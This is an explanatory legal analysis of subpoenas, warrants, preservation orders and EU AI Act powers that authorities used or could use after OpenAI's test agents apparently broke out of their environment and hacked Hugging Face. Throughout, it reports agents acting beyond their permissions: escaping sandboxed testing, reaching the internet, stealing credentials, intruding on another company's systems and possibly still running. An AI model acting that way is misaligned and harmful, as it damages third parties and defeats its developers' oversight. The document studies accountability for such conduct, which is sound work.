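Alabama, one of the 15 states, used its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The relevant section, *Discovery of Information* (Code of Alabama, 2023), lets the attorney general subpoena any person before starting a lawsuit to investigate possible violations, and sets no minimum response time. Alabama gave OpenAI 25 days to respond. In May, it had given the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, 21 days in an inquiry into its fundraising (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

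Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) said it wanted to know whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products had violated consumer-protection law. That law fits the incident a little awkwardly, because OpenAI's agents were running internal tests and Hugging Face was not complaining about something it had bought. The state would presumably have to show that OpenAI had misled its customers about its safety practices.

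*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, contains 16 very broad requests. Alabama wanted all documents about the intrusion and the testing that led to it, the names of everyone involved, a description of the safety measures, and all documents about any other unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model. It also told OpenAI to identify every network, account, credential and computer involved, which would have been a good question to ask on the first day. But Alabama did not ask whether any of the models were still running or who could stop them. It also did not ask for activity logs or transcripts by name, although its definition of a document is broad enough to include them.

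Alabama's demand for "all materials" about the unreleased model, OpenAI's most capable, would include the weights if read literally. The instructions call for delivery on a CD-ROM, DVD or external hard drive to an office in Montgomery. The state probably didn't intend to have the weights delivered that way, but a demand drafted from standard definitions can accidentally cover something dangerous, which gives the company's lawyers an easy first objection.

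The standard format suits email better than transcripts. Alabama wanted most documents as images of letter-sized pages, so a million-word transcript would become about 2,000 images. It accepted databases in their original form, with any keys needed to read them, which would also be the sensible format for transcripts.

Other standard instructions were more useful. OpenAI had to stop destroying relevant documents and tell the state at once about any loss. For each document that no longer existed, it had to explain who had destroyed it, when, how and why. A truthful answer would establish what happened to the agents' first message board when OpenAI rebuilt its server on 6 July. OpenAI also had to list every document it withheld as privileged, and someone at the company had to swear that the response was complete.

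Alabama also told OpenAI to name every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. Those employees could be the most valuable witnesses, but the request makes the company compile a list of its own critics, which puts them at risk. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, relays a report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed having been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research for the review of the incident. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. An investigator could subpoena such people directly, and a private confidentiality agreement would not normally excuse them from answering.

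Alabama does not appear to have said publicly what it received. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack*, expected Alabama to share OpenAI's responses with other states. Sharing would spare those states from drafting 14 more subpoenas, but it may also make a company more cautious about what it gives the first state.

### What California says it received

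California was not among the 15 states. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, subpoena records and send written questions in matters within their jurisdiction. Duball notes that on the day of the subpoena, OpenAI disclosed that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations about "misaligned activity" by its models.

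The California Attorney General's Office sued forty-seven days later. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. Neither depends on SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

California alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, although the company had acknowledged to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly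 disclosed only 27 of those incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company's effort since July had been "extensive and transparent", and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would keep sharing information. The company also said it had notified affected organisations and commissioned an independent report (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). In its published statements, OpenAI does not say whether California's description of its subpoena response is accurate.

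No court has ruled on these allegations. They and OpenAI's reply could both be true, because a company can publish a long technical report and still give investigators few of the records behind it. California did get one important piece of information, the figure of more than 80, which was apparently not public. Companies also normally produce documents in stages while lawyers negotiate, and 47 days is not especially long for that. But if OpenAI had counted the incidents, it presumably had a list of them that it could have handed over quickly.

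California's complaint alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI's technical report dates the company's own alert to 19 July, a day before the two companies matched their evidence. Complete system logs and messages from 19 and 20 July would show who knew what.

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. These penalties would be for the business practices, and OpenAI could be penalized for an incomplete answer to the subpoena only if a court had first ordered a fuller one.

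The lawsuit also lets California get evidence through the ordinary exchange of documents between parties. Under state rules, a plaintiff can normally send its first requests ten days after serving the lawsuit, and the defendant has 30 days to respond. If California served OpenAI on 16 November and sent requests as soon as it could, the response would be due on 26 December, day 158.

### Objections that usually narrow a demand

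When a company receives an administrative subpoena, its lawyers usually send a letter of objections, produce the least sensitive material and offer to negotiate over the rest. This is fairly safe, because most such subpoenas carry no penalty until a court orders compliance. The company can also ask a court to cancel or limit the demand. In a Federal Trade Commission investigation, it first petitions the commission, normally within 20 days.

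Courts tend to favour the government in these disputes. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a newspaper publisher refused to give federal labour officials its records. The Supreme Court held that officials did not need probable cause to think the publisher had broken the law. It required instead that the legislature had authorised the inquiry, that the records were relevant to it, and that the demand was not excessive for its purpose.

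In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order requiring salt producers to report how they were complying with a court decree. The Court wrote that agencies may check on corporations even out of "nothing more than official curiosity", provided that the agency has authority for the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. State courts, including California's, generally apply much the same test.

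Under that test, OpenAI would very likely lose if it argued that Alabama could not see any logs of the intrusion. It would have a better argument against producing every document about any employee's complaint about any test. A judge who agreed would usually narrow the request to certain dates, systems or people and then enforce it. A company can also object to the cost of complying, but federal courts often expect it to show that compliance would seriously disrupt its normal business. A frontier developer would find that difficult to show now that AI agents can search its transcripts.

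Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. An activity log exists before any lawyer is involved, so sending it to a lawyer does not make it privileged.

Disputes are more likely over the reports that investigators write afterwards. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant, which the bank withheld from customers who sued. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over, largely because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. Courts could order AI developers to hand over their reports on the same grounds, since developers also need to know what caused an incident for engineering reasons. Many companies now commission two reports,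 one for engineers and one for lawyers, and an authority should ask for the engineers' version.

Unlike a corporation, staff can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. If an engineer who had dismissed an alert refused to testify, investigators would have to rely on logs and messages unless they could offer immunity.

Trade secret objections affect how a company discloses information more often than whether it has to. A judge can limit who sees the material, ban copying, or require officials to read it on the company's premises. California law recognises a privilege for trade secrets, except where it would conceal fraud or cause injustice, so a developer has a somewhat stronger argument in that state's courts. The objection is most persuasive for weights and training methods, since nobody can undo a leak, and much weaker for a list of outside addresses that an agent contacted.

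### Objections that can defeat one

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule requiring hotels to show police their guest records on request. Refusing was a crime punishable by up to six months in jail, and hotel operators had no chance to object before a judge first. The Supreme Court struck the rule down 5–4, holding that officials normally have to give a business a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before punishing it for refusing. A hearing takes place only if the business asks for one.

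Alabama's subpoena passes this test easily, because the state can enforce it only by asking a court to compel an answer. A new law that fined a developer for every hour it withheld logs would probably fail unless the developer had a chance to object before being fined. A company prosecuted for wilful refusal under section 705 of the Defense Production Act might even cite *Patel* in its defence, if the government had never taken the dispute to court.

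The ruling does not apply in emergencies, or to a few closely regulated industries such as mining and firearms dealing. AI development is unlikely to count as such an industry yet. The Court also said that officers who suspect a hotel might tamper with its records can guard the records until the hearing. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is an order to preserve the logs unchanged until the dispute over who may read them is resolved.

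A demand also fails if the official had no authority to make it. OpenAI could argue that tests on its research computers are not trade in Alabama and are therefore outside that state's authority. Alabama could answer that OpenAI sells ChatGPT there and tells customers that it is safe. Alabama probably has the better argument, but it would need a court with jurisdiction over an out-of-state company, and it might have to start a second case in California to enforce the result. California does not have this problem because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but the state unfortunately took 71 days to serve a subpoena.

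Constitutional objections can stop a demand that reaches into politics, religion or the press. In November 2023, New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a faith-based organisation that offers pregnancy services, for information including the identities of its donors. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Saved the First Amendment From a Preclusion Trap* (2026), an opinion article strongly critical of the state, reports that the subpoena covered up to ten years of information. First Choice sued in federal court, which twice dismissed the case as premature, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2025).

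On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the Court found the subpoena had already injured First Choice's freedom of association. The ruling did not settle whether the state could enforce the subpoena. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026) reports that in June, about 31 months after the state issued the subpoena, First Choice was still asking a judge to block it.

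The law firm Sidley's note *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* suggests that other recipients of state demands may now be able to go to federal court. A developer would have difficulty challenging a demand for server logs there, because logs don't reveal anyone's donors or beliefs. OpenAI might have a better chance of challenging Alabama's request for the names of employees who had complained about safety.

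A company can also object that a subpoena is retaliatory. Texas's attorney general demanded records from Media Matters, a group that had published critical research about the social network X. A federal judge blocked the demand in April 2024, and an appeals court upheld that decision in May 2025, because the demand was probably a response to the group's reporting. An AI developer that had publicly criticised an official shortly before receiving a subpoena could make a similar claim, but it would still have to explain why an obvious reason for the inquiry, such as the hacking of a company, was not the real one.

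Companies sometimes object that a demand forces them to speak. This objection is weak when the demand is for existing records or factual answers, and in *Morton Salt* the Supreme Court upheld an order to write a report. It is stronger when a company must give opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X in its challenge to parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. An authority investigating an incident can mostly avoid the objection by asking what the agents did rather than how dangerous the company thinks they were.

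If the transcripts contain customers' conversations, federal law on stored communications may require a search warrant rather than a subpoena.

### From refusal to contempt

To enforce a subpoena, the authority applies to a court, submitting a copy of the demand and a sworn explanation of why it needs the records. The judge usually orders the company to explain by a set date why it should not comply. There is no trial and often no live testimony. If the demand meets the *Morton Salt* test, the judge orders the company to comply by a new deadline.

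The procedure is simple but can be slow. On 5 October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission asked a federal court in San Francisco to make Elon Musk testify about buying shares in Twitter. A magistrate judge ordered him to testify on 10 February 2024, 128 days later. Nobody's safety depended on that testimony, and a judge can move much faster in an urgent case. The authority can ask for a hearing within days and a shortened schedule for written arguments.

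The authority then has to show what harm the delay would cause. It could persuade a judge that a request is urgent because stolen credentials might still work or copies of a model might still be running, but it could not show the same urgency for ten years of staff complaints. Combining the two requests in one subpoena slows down the urgent one, so an authority would do better to issue them separately.

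A company can normally appeal an enforcement order immediately, but the appeal does not automatically pause the order. The Supreme Court held in *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992) that a party can comply and still continue its appeal, because a court that later finds the demand unlawful can order the government to return or destroy the material. This remedy is a good reason to refuse a pause for activity logs, but a less convincing one for weights.

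Fines for contempt can grow very quickly. In early 2023 a federal judge set a fine for Twitter because it had not produced data from Donald Trump's account. The fine began at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. The fine for the tenth day alone would have been $25.6 million. Prosecutors in that case had a search warrant, but judges have similar contempt powers when a company disobeys an order to comply with a subpoena.

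A court can hold a company in contempt only if the company was able to obey the order. A developer that deleted its logs before it had any duty to keep them could not be in contempt for failing to produce them. Encrypted weights, such as those of the main model from the July incident, are a harder case, and a judge would want to know whether anyone still held the keys.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

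The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The case is private litigation and involved neither an administrative subpoena nor an emergency, but it provides an actual timeline of a dispute over a frontier developer's logs.

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased themselves. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its customers' privacy choices, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected the objection on 26 June. OpenAI had to keep preserving new data until 26 September. It could not recover anything it had deleted before 13 May.

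Getting access to the conversations took longer. The news organisations asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of a 20 million sample. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and was drawn from a total in the tens of billions. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, lost on 2 December, and appealed to Stein, who upheld the order on 5 January 2026, 59 days after Wang issued it.

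An authority investigating the July incident would have had an easier case than the newspapers. Most of OpenAI's arguments concerned the privacy of people uninvolved in the lawsuit, whereas the July agents were running the company's own evaluations. METR's set of about 1,300 transcripts is also some 15,000 times smaller than the lawsuit's sample of chats, although each transcript may be far longer than a chat. A demand for ordinary customer traffic would meet the same objections the newspapers faced. The authority should then ask for a preservation order immediately and argue about the sample afterwards, since Wang's order took effect while the objections were still pending.

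### Which delays the law required

Legal requirements explain very little of the delay in the first 71 days. Anyone can write a preservation letter, and a single attorney general could have sent one on 22 July and let the others sign a second version later. Alabama's statute has no waiting period before a subpoena, so the law did not require the 30 days the state took to sign one. The law did not require most of California's 71 days either. Some offices should also have known whom to contact, because a group of states had subpoenaed OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT's users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

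The attorneys general had some excuse for the delay. OpenAI's first notice was short, few state offices employ people who can draft questions about AI agents, and a poorly targeted subpoena invites objections. Alabama defined the intrusion partly by reference to Hugging Face's technical timeline as it stood on 19 August, the day before signing, so its lawyers had evidently used the time to learn more. They could still have sent four short questions first. METR had its wider set of transcripts before Alabama signed anything, and published its findings 19 days before Alabama's deadline.

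The law partly determines how long a company has to respond. A judge would not enforce a two-day deadline for 16 requests as broad as Alabama's, but would probably accept a few days for a list of the systems the agents had reached. The time for objections and a court hearing is due entirely to the law, because under *Patel* a company is normally entitled to be heard before it faces a penalty.

An attorney general could have served OpenAI with four questions on 22 July and required answers by 27 July. If OpenAI had refused, and the state had gone to court on the afternoon of the 27th and obtained an expedited ruling in one to four weeks, the order would have come between 3 and 24 August. Alabama announced its subpoena on 24 August.

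It is harder to say who was responsible for the 47 days between California's subpoena and its lawsuit. If California's allegations are right, OpenAI caused much of that delay, but California does not appear to have asked a court to enforce the subpoena before it sued. With a two-week deadline and an application to court on 15 October, California could have had an expedited order between 22 October and 12 November. On the timetable of the Musk case, it would have waited until 20 February 2027.

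## Search warrants, preservation requests and emergency production orders

Investigators who suspect a crime can sometimes get evidence much faster than a civil authority can. California took 71 days to serve its subpoena on OpenAI, while an FBI agent with good grounds can often get a search warrant the same day. But the agent first has to persuade a judge that somebody probably committed a crime, which is difficult when software broke into a system without anyone instructing it to.

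### Warrants by telephone and grand jury subpoenas

To get a federal search warrant, an agent gives a judge a sworn statement showing probable cause, which means a reasonable likelihood that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. Rule 4.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets the judge consider the application by telephone or electronically. Writing the statement takes an estimated four to eight hours and the judge's review another one or two, so the warrant should be ready within ten hours. Agents then normally have up to 14 days to carry out the search, and they may copy data on the spot and read it later.

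The company need not be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper for photographs of people who had attacked officers, although nobody suspected the newspaper of a crime. The FBI could likewise search a developer whose customer had used a model to commit a crime. Because a judge has already reviewed the grounds for the search, the company usually gets no hearing beforehand, which avoids most of the delay that objections to a subpoena cause.

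A grand jury subpoena takes less evidence to obtain, because prosecutors don't have to show probable cause. They issue it on behalf of a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide in private whether to charge someone with a serious federal crime. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) that a company objecting on relevance grounds must show there is no reasonable possibility that the records will help the investigation. Prosecutors can also use these subpoenas to make staff testify. The company often gets a couple of weeks to respond and can object in court, as it can to an administrative subpoena.

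Investigators could not have justified a search of OpenAI until about July 20, when the two companies matched their evidence. Before then, the better targets were the services the intruder had used, including the outside storage account and the third party's computing environment. Records from those services might have led investigators to OpenAI.

### Customers' conversations and a developer's own logs

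The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies that carry, store or process the public's communications may disclose them. Congress passed it before chatbots existed, and a court could conceivably decide that it doesn't cover conversations with a model. Developers generally behave as if the Act applies. OpenAI (2026) tells American authorities that it requires a warrant to disclose the content of a user's conversations, and a subpoena or court order to disclose other account data.

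The logs of the July evaluations were OpenAI's own business records, which the Act does not protect, so a grand jury subpoena would have been enough to obtain them. OpenAI was also free to give them to the FBI without any order.

| Evidence | Usual American instrument |
| --- | --- |
| Customers' prompts and the model's answers | Search warrant |
| Transcripts of an agent working for a customer | Search warrant |
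| A customer's name and email address | Subpoena |
| Logs and transcripts of internal tests | Grand jury subpoena, or a warrant if the company might delete them |
| Weights | Grand jury subpoena or warrant, preferably with limits on copying |
| Staff testimony | Grand jury subpoena |

OpenAI's policy also requires a request to identify the user account and the period it covers. Investigators who know only that some AI agent has attacked a hospital can't do that. The company notifies users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. Prosecutors who don't want to alert a suspect should therefore get a court order forbidding notice.

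### Ninety days of preservation

Section 2703(f) of the Act lets a government agency require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant or other order. The agency can renew the request for another 90 days. A request doesn't require a judge's approval or any particular level of evidence, so an agent could send one within minutes of a telephone call. A request made on 16 July would have lasted until 14 October, or until 12 January 2027 if renewed.

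It is less clear that section 2703(f) covers internal test logs. The section refers to "records and other evidence" in the provider's possession, which sounds broad enough, but the Act is mainly about customers' communications, and OpenAI promises to preserve only user data. An agent who wanted internal logs would do better to send an ordinary letter as well and rely on the law against obstruction. Section 2703(f) sets no penalty, whereas anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, so OpenAI's lawyers would probably have worried more about a letter from the FBI than about the one from state attorneys general on 3 August.

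### Asking a company to disclose data in an emergency

Under the Stored Communications Act, a provider may give the government a customer's data without legal process if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires it. The provider can refuse without penalty. OpenAI decides case by case, and asks officials to explain why they have no time to get a court order and how the data would help avert the harm.

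OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the total number of requests the company received from officials in the first half of 2026. An earlier OpenAI report also shows how many requests led to disclosure. Anthropic publishes similar figures.

| Company and period | Emergency requests | Data disclosed | Requests for content | Data disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 10 | 1 | 75 | 62 |
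| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 28 | Not given | 146 | Not given |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of requests for content, which normally come with a warrant, but in response to only one of ten emergency requests. The company's table gives no reasons for the other nine. OpenAI may have doubted that they were emergencies, or it may have had no matching data. Ten requests are too few to give a reliable rate, but an official with a real emergency should start a warrant application at the same time as the emergency request. The companies' figures do not show how long they took to answer.

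The intrusion at Hugging Face would not have qualified as an emergency because it endangered nobody's life, but an agent interfering with a hospital's systems very likely would.

### What is known of the FBI's part in July

After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had acted without malicious intent. Prosecutors can continue without the victim's cooperation, but a statement like Delangue's would not help them prove a crime.

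Reuters reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI alerted it to the agents' role, but could not establish whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation (carried in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*). The FBI declined to comment for that report and for Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). Neither report mentions a warrant or grand jury subpoena, but the public would not necessarily know if there had been one.

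OpenAI said the Reuters account contained "several inaccuracies" but would not identify them. OpenAI's later technical report differs from Reuters on a few dates. Reuters' sources said the two companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July, while OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, though only as a customer. Reuters also dates the agents' attempt to break out to around 9 July, while OpenAI says they first had internet access on 8 July.

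Reuters and OpenAI mostly agree on when OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. Reuters reported that this happened only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July, and OpenAI dates it to 20 July. OpenAI said in its first public notice that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but according to the technical report, nothing at the time connected the alert to Hugging Face.

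### Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), usually called the e-Evidence Regulation, a judge in one member state can send an order directly to a service provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider has ten days to produce the data. The regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today* compares the ten-day deadline with up to 120 days for the older European Investigation Order and an average of ten months for mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect the evidence.

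The limit is eight hours in an emergency, which the regulation defines as an imminent threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety. A threat to critical infrastructure also counts, but only if disrupting or destroying the infrastructure would create such a threat to people, for example by cutting off basic supplies. The ordinary ten-day limit would have applied to the July intrusion, but an attack on a water system could well count as an emergency.

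A prosecutor can order a company to identify a user, but only a judge or court can approve an order for content or for most network and session records. In an emergency, police who cannot reach a judge or prosecutor in time may order a company to identify a user or preserve any data, but they must get approval within 48 hours. A judge must still approve an order to produce transcripts, even when the company will have only eight hours to answer.

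Orders for content usually require an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Attacks on computer systems qualify whatever the sentence, so the regulation is fairly well suited to hacking by AI agents. But the offence must already have taken place, so police could not use an order to check whether a model was about to cause harm.

When investigators order content or most network records, they generally have to notify an authority in the country where the provider's representative is based. They can skip this step if the crime took place in their own country and the person whose data they want lives there. The notified authority can refuse on four grounds:

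- legal privilege, immunity or press freedom protects the data
- the order would clearly breach a fundamental right
- a court has already tried the person for the same offence
- the conduct is not a crime in the notified country, with exceptions for listed serious offences

In ordinary cases, the provider waits up to ten days for the authority to decide whether to object. In an emergency, the provider hands over the data within eight hours, but the authority has 96 hours to object. Investigators could therefore use a transcript for more than three days and then have to delete it if the authority objects.

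A badly drafted order may cause a longer delay. If the order lacks information the provider needs to carry it out, the provider may ask for clarification, and its deadline stops until the issuing authority replies. The authority has five days to do so. During an AI incident, investigators may not know the name of the model or the account, so an eight-hour deadline could easily become several days.

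Member states must be able to fine a provider up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, that is up to $400 million, a much more serious threat than most of the American penalties. But the issuing authority must first ask its counterpart in the provider's country to enforce the order, and the counterpart has five working days to decide whether to recognise the order.

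National preparations were also incomplete when the rules took effect. According to HaystackID, only 11 member states had adopted the accompanying legislation by late July. Ireland was one of them, which is useful because OpenAI serves its European users through an Irish company. OpenAI's January 2026 policy generally directs police outside Ireland to mutual legal assistance, but any valid European order would override that policy.

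American law may prevent a company from complying with a production order from an EU country. The Stored Communications Act generally prohibits American providers from giving the content of communications to foreign authorities, and the EU and the United States have no agreement that removes this prohibition. A provider that believes an order conflicts with American law can object within ten days, which suspends the order until a court in the issuing country reviews it.

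### Are chatbots and research clusters covered?

The e-Evidence Regulation covers online services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot that each user talks to alone probably falls outside the first category, because the regulation does not count communication between a user and the provider. But ChatGPT introduced group chats in late 2025, and Reed Smith's *Understanding the scope of the e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* says that a messaging function can be enough even if it is secondary.

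The storage test is harder to apply. Many people use a chatbot's saved conversations and uploaded files as an archive, but others ask a question and never return to it. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) concludes that the definition is so unclear that it will require case-by-case decisions. A chat service with group conversations and saved files would probably be covered, but a developer's interface for business customers that stores nothing probably would not. The developer would have little to hand over from such an interface anyway, because the regulation covers only data already stored when an order arrives, according to Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package*.

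OpenAI's research cluster almost certainly falls outside the regulation. Even if OpenAI is a covered provider, authorities can order only data related to services it offers in the EU, and the July agents were running internal tests. Hugging Face is very probably covered because it hosts models and datasets for its users, and the company that hosted the agents' storage account may be too. If the regulation had applied in July, a European judge could have ordered much of the evidence that pointed to OpenAI, but not OpenAI's own logs.

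### The UK–US data access agreement

Britain, unlike the EU, has an agreement with the United States that since October 2022 has let British authorities investigating serious crime send orders directly to American providers. The Stored Communications Act does not stop the providers from answering these orders. Under the Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019, a British judge normally gives the company seven days to comply but can set a shorter period.

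British authorities may not use the agreement to target Americans or anyone in the United States. It also concerns data that companies hold for their users, so it would not have covered OpenAI's tests. Apple reports British warrants under the agreement separately. OpenAI and Anthropic do not, so their figures do not show whether British police have used the agreement to get conversations with AI models.

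### Where criminal investigators may struggle

The main American hacking law applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff meant the agent to attack Hugging Face. The FBI would therefore have had a stronger case for a warrant on 20 July than on 22 July. On the 20th there was a break-in with evidence leading to OpenAI. By the 22nd there was also a public explanation, which Hugging Face seemed to accept, that no person had intended the break-in.

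A grand jury could still have investigated, because it may look into a matter just to satisfy itself that nobody broke the law. It could have asked whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the hacking and let it continue. Cases where a customer tells an agent to break into something are much simpler, and criminal investigators will probably be most useful in those.

Grand jury secrecy may prevent investigators from sharing the evidence they obtain. It binds prosecutors and the agents who help them, and they generally need a court's permission to give the material to officials with other duties. An exception covers officials responding to certain threats, including sabotage and terrorism, but it is unclear whether sabotage includes damage that no person intended. The FBI might therefore have a list of stolen credentials that it could not give to CISA while CISA was warning companies about them.

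The secrecy rule does not bind the company that receives the subpoena, so CISA could ask the developer for the same list. The FBI can also share evidence from a search warrant more easily, unless a judge has sealed it. That is a good reason to seek a warrant when other agencies need the results quickly, even if a subpoena would be enough.

A warrant has to describe what agents may take, but they may not know what to list when the target is a frontier developer's systems. The logs may be in a rented data centre in another state, in a format that only the developer's own tools can read. Agents who are unsure tend to take too much. In 1990 the Secret Service seized computers from Steve Jackson Games, a small Texas publisher, while investigating an employee. It kept some of them for months, along with an unpublished book and customers' private messages, and a court later awarded more than $50,000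 in damages. Seizing a developer's servers could also cut off thousands of businesses unconnected to the incident.

Agents would probably give the warrant to the company and let its engineers copy the records. That is quicker and safer, but the FBI then depends on people it may be investigating to find everything. It could bring in specialists from CAISI to check the engineers' work. But if those specialists were assisting a grand jury, they could not normally share what they learned with their own agency.

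## The European Commission's powers to demand information and access to models

A European judge's order for electronic evidence covers only services offered in the EU, so it could not have reached OpenAI's internal tests. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission powers over the developers themselves. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Act calls a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market a provider. Providers have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

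OpenAI published its first account of the July incident 12 days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, so at first the Commission could ask questions but not compel answers. The Commission can now demand documents and information under Article 91 and access to a model under Article 92, and it can fine a company under Article 101 for refusing either.

### What a request has to contain

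Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation that providers must keep, plus any other information it needs to assess whether they are complying with the Act. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. The Commission chooses the deadline, and no minimum applies, so it could ask for a list of affected systems within a day, although a court might annul a deadline that no company could meet.

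"Additional information" is broad enough to include activity logs, transcripts and model configuration if they help show whether the company followed the Act. Their relevance should be easy to show after a serious incident, because providers of models "with systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones) must assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, secure their models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

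The Commission can send the same questions to many providers at once, and has done so. With these powers, it could have questioned every frontier developer on 16 July. But Article 91 applies only to providers of general-purpose models. It would not have let the Commission demand records from the company that hosted the agents' storage account, or from a victim that had no model of its own. It also does not expressly let the Commission order companies to preserve records. A company would risk a fine for deleting records after receiving a request for them, but not for deleting records the request didn't cover.

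The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before sending a request. The Office prefers to begin informally, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as a "first tool of choice". Article 91 does not make the dialogue compulsory, so officials could skip it in an emergency.

A company's lawyers may answer the Commission's requests on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. EU courts have held in competition cases that a company must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, but need not admit breaking the law. Legal privilege in those cases covers advice from independent lawyers qualified in the EU, but not from in-house or American lawyers. If the courts apply the same rules under the AI Act, the Commission might be able to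 demand a lawyer's memo about an incident that a US attorney general could not.

### Access to weights, servers and employees' tools

The European Commission's *Article 92* goes further by letting officials or their experts test the model themselves. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance, if the answers it received under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. An evaluation for systemic risks does not require an earlier request for information, so it suits an incident better.

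In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Act does not require a meeting for this consultation, and an emergency procedure by email would save a lot of time.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access can mean. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. Under its Article 2, the Commission can ask for any of these if they suit the purpose of the evaluation:

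- the model's programming interface
- internal access, up to every level of access that employees have
- source code and weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model

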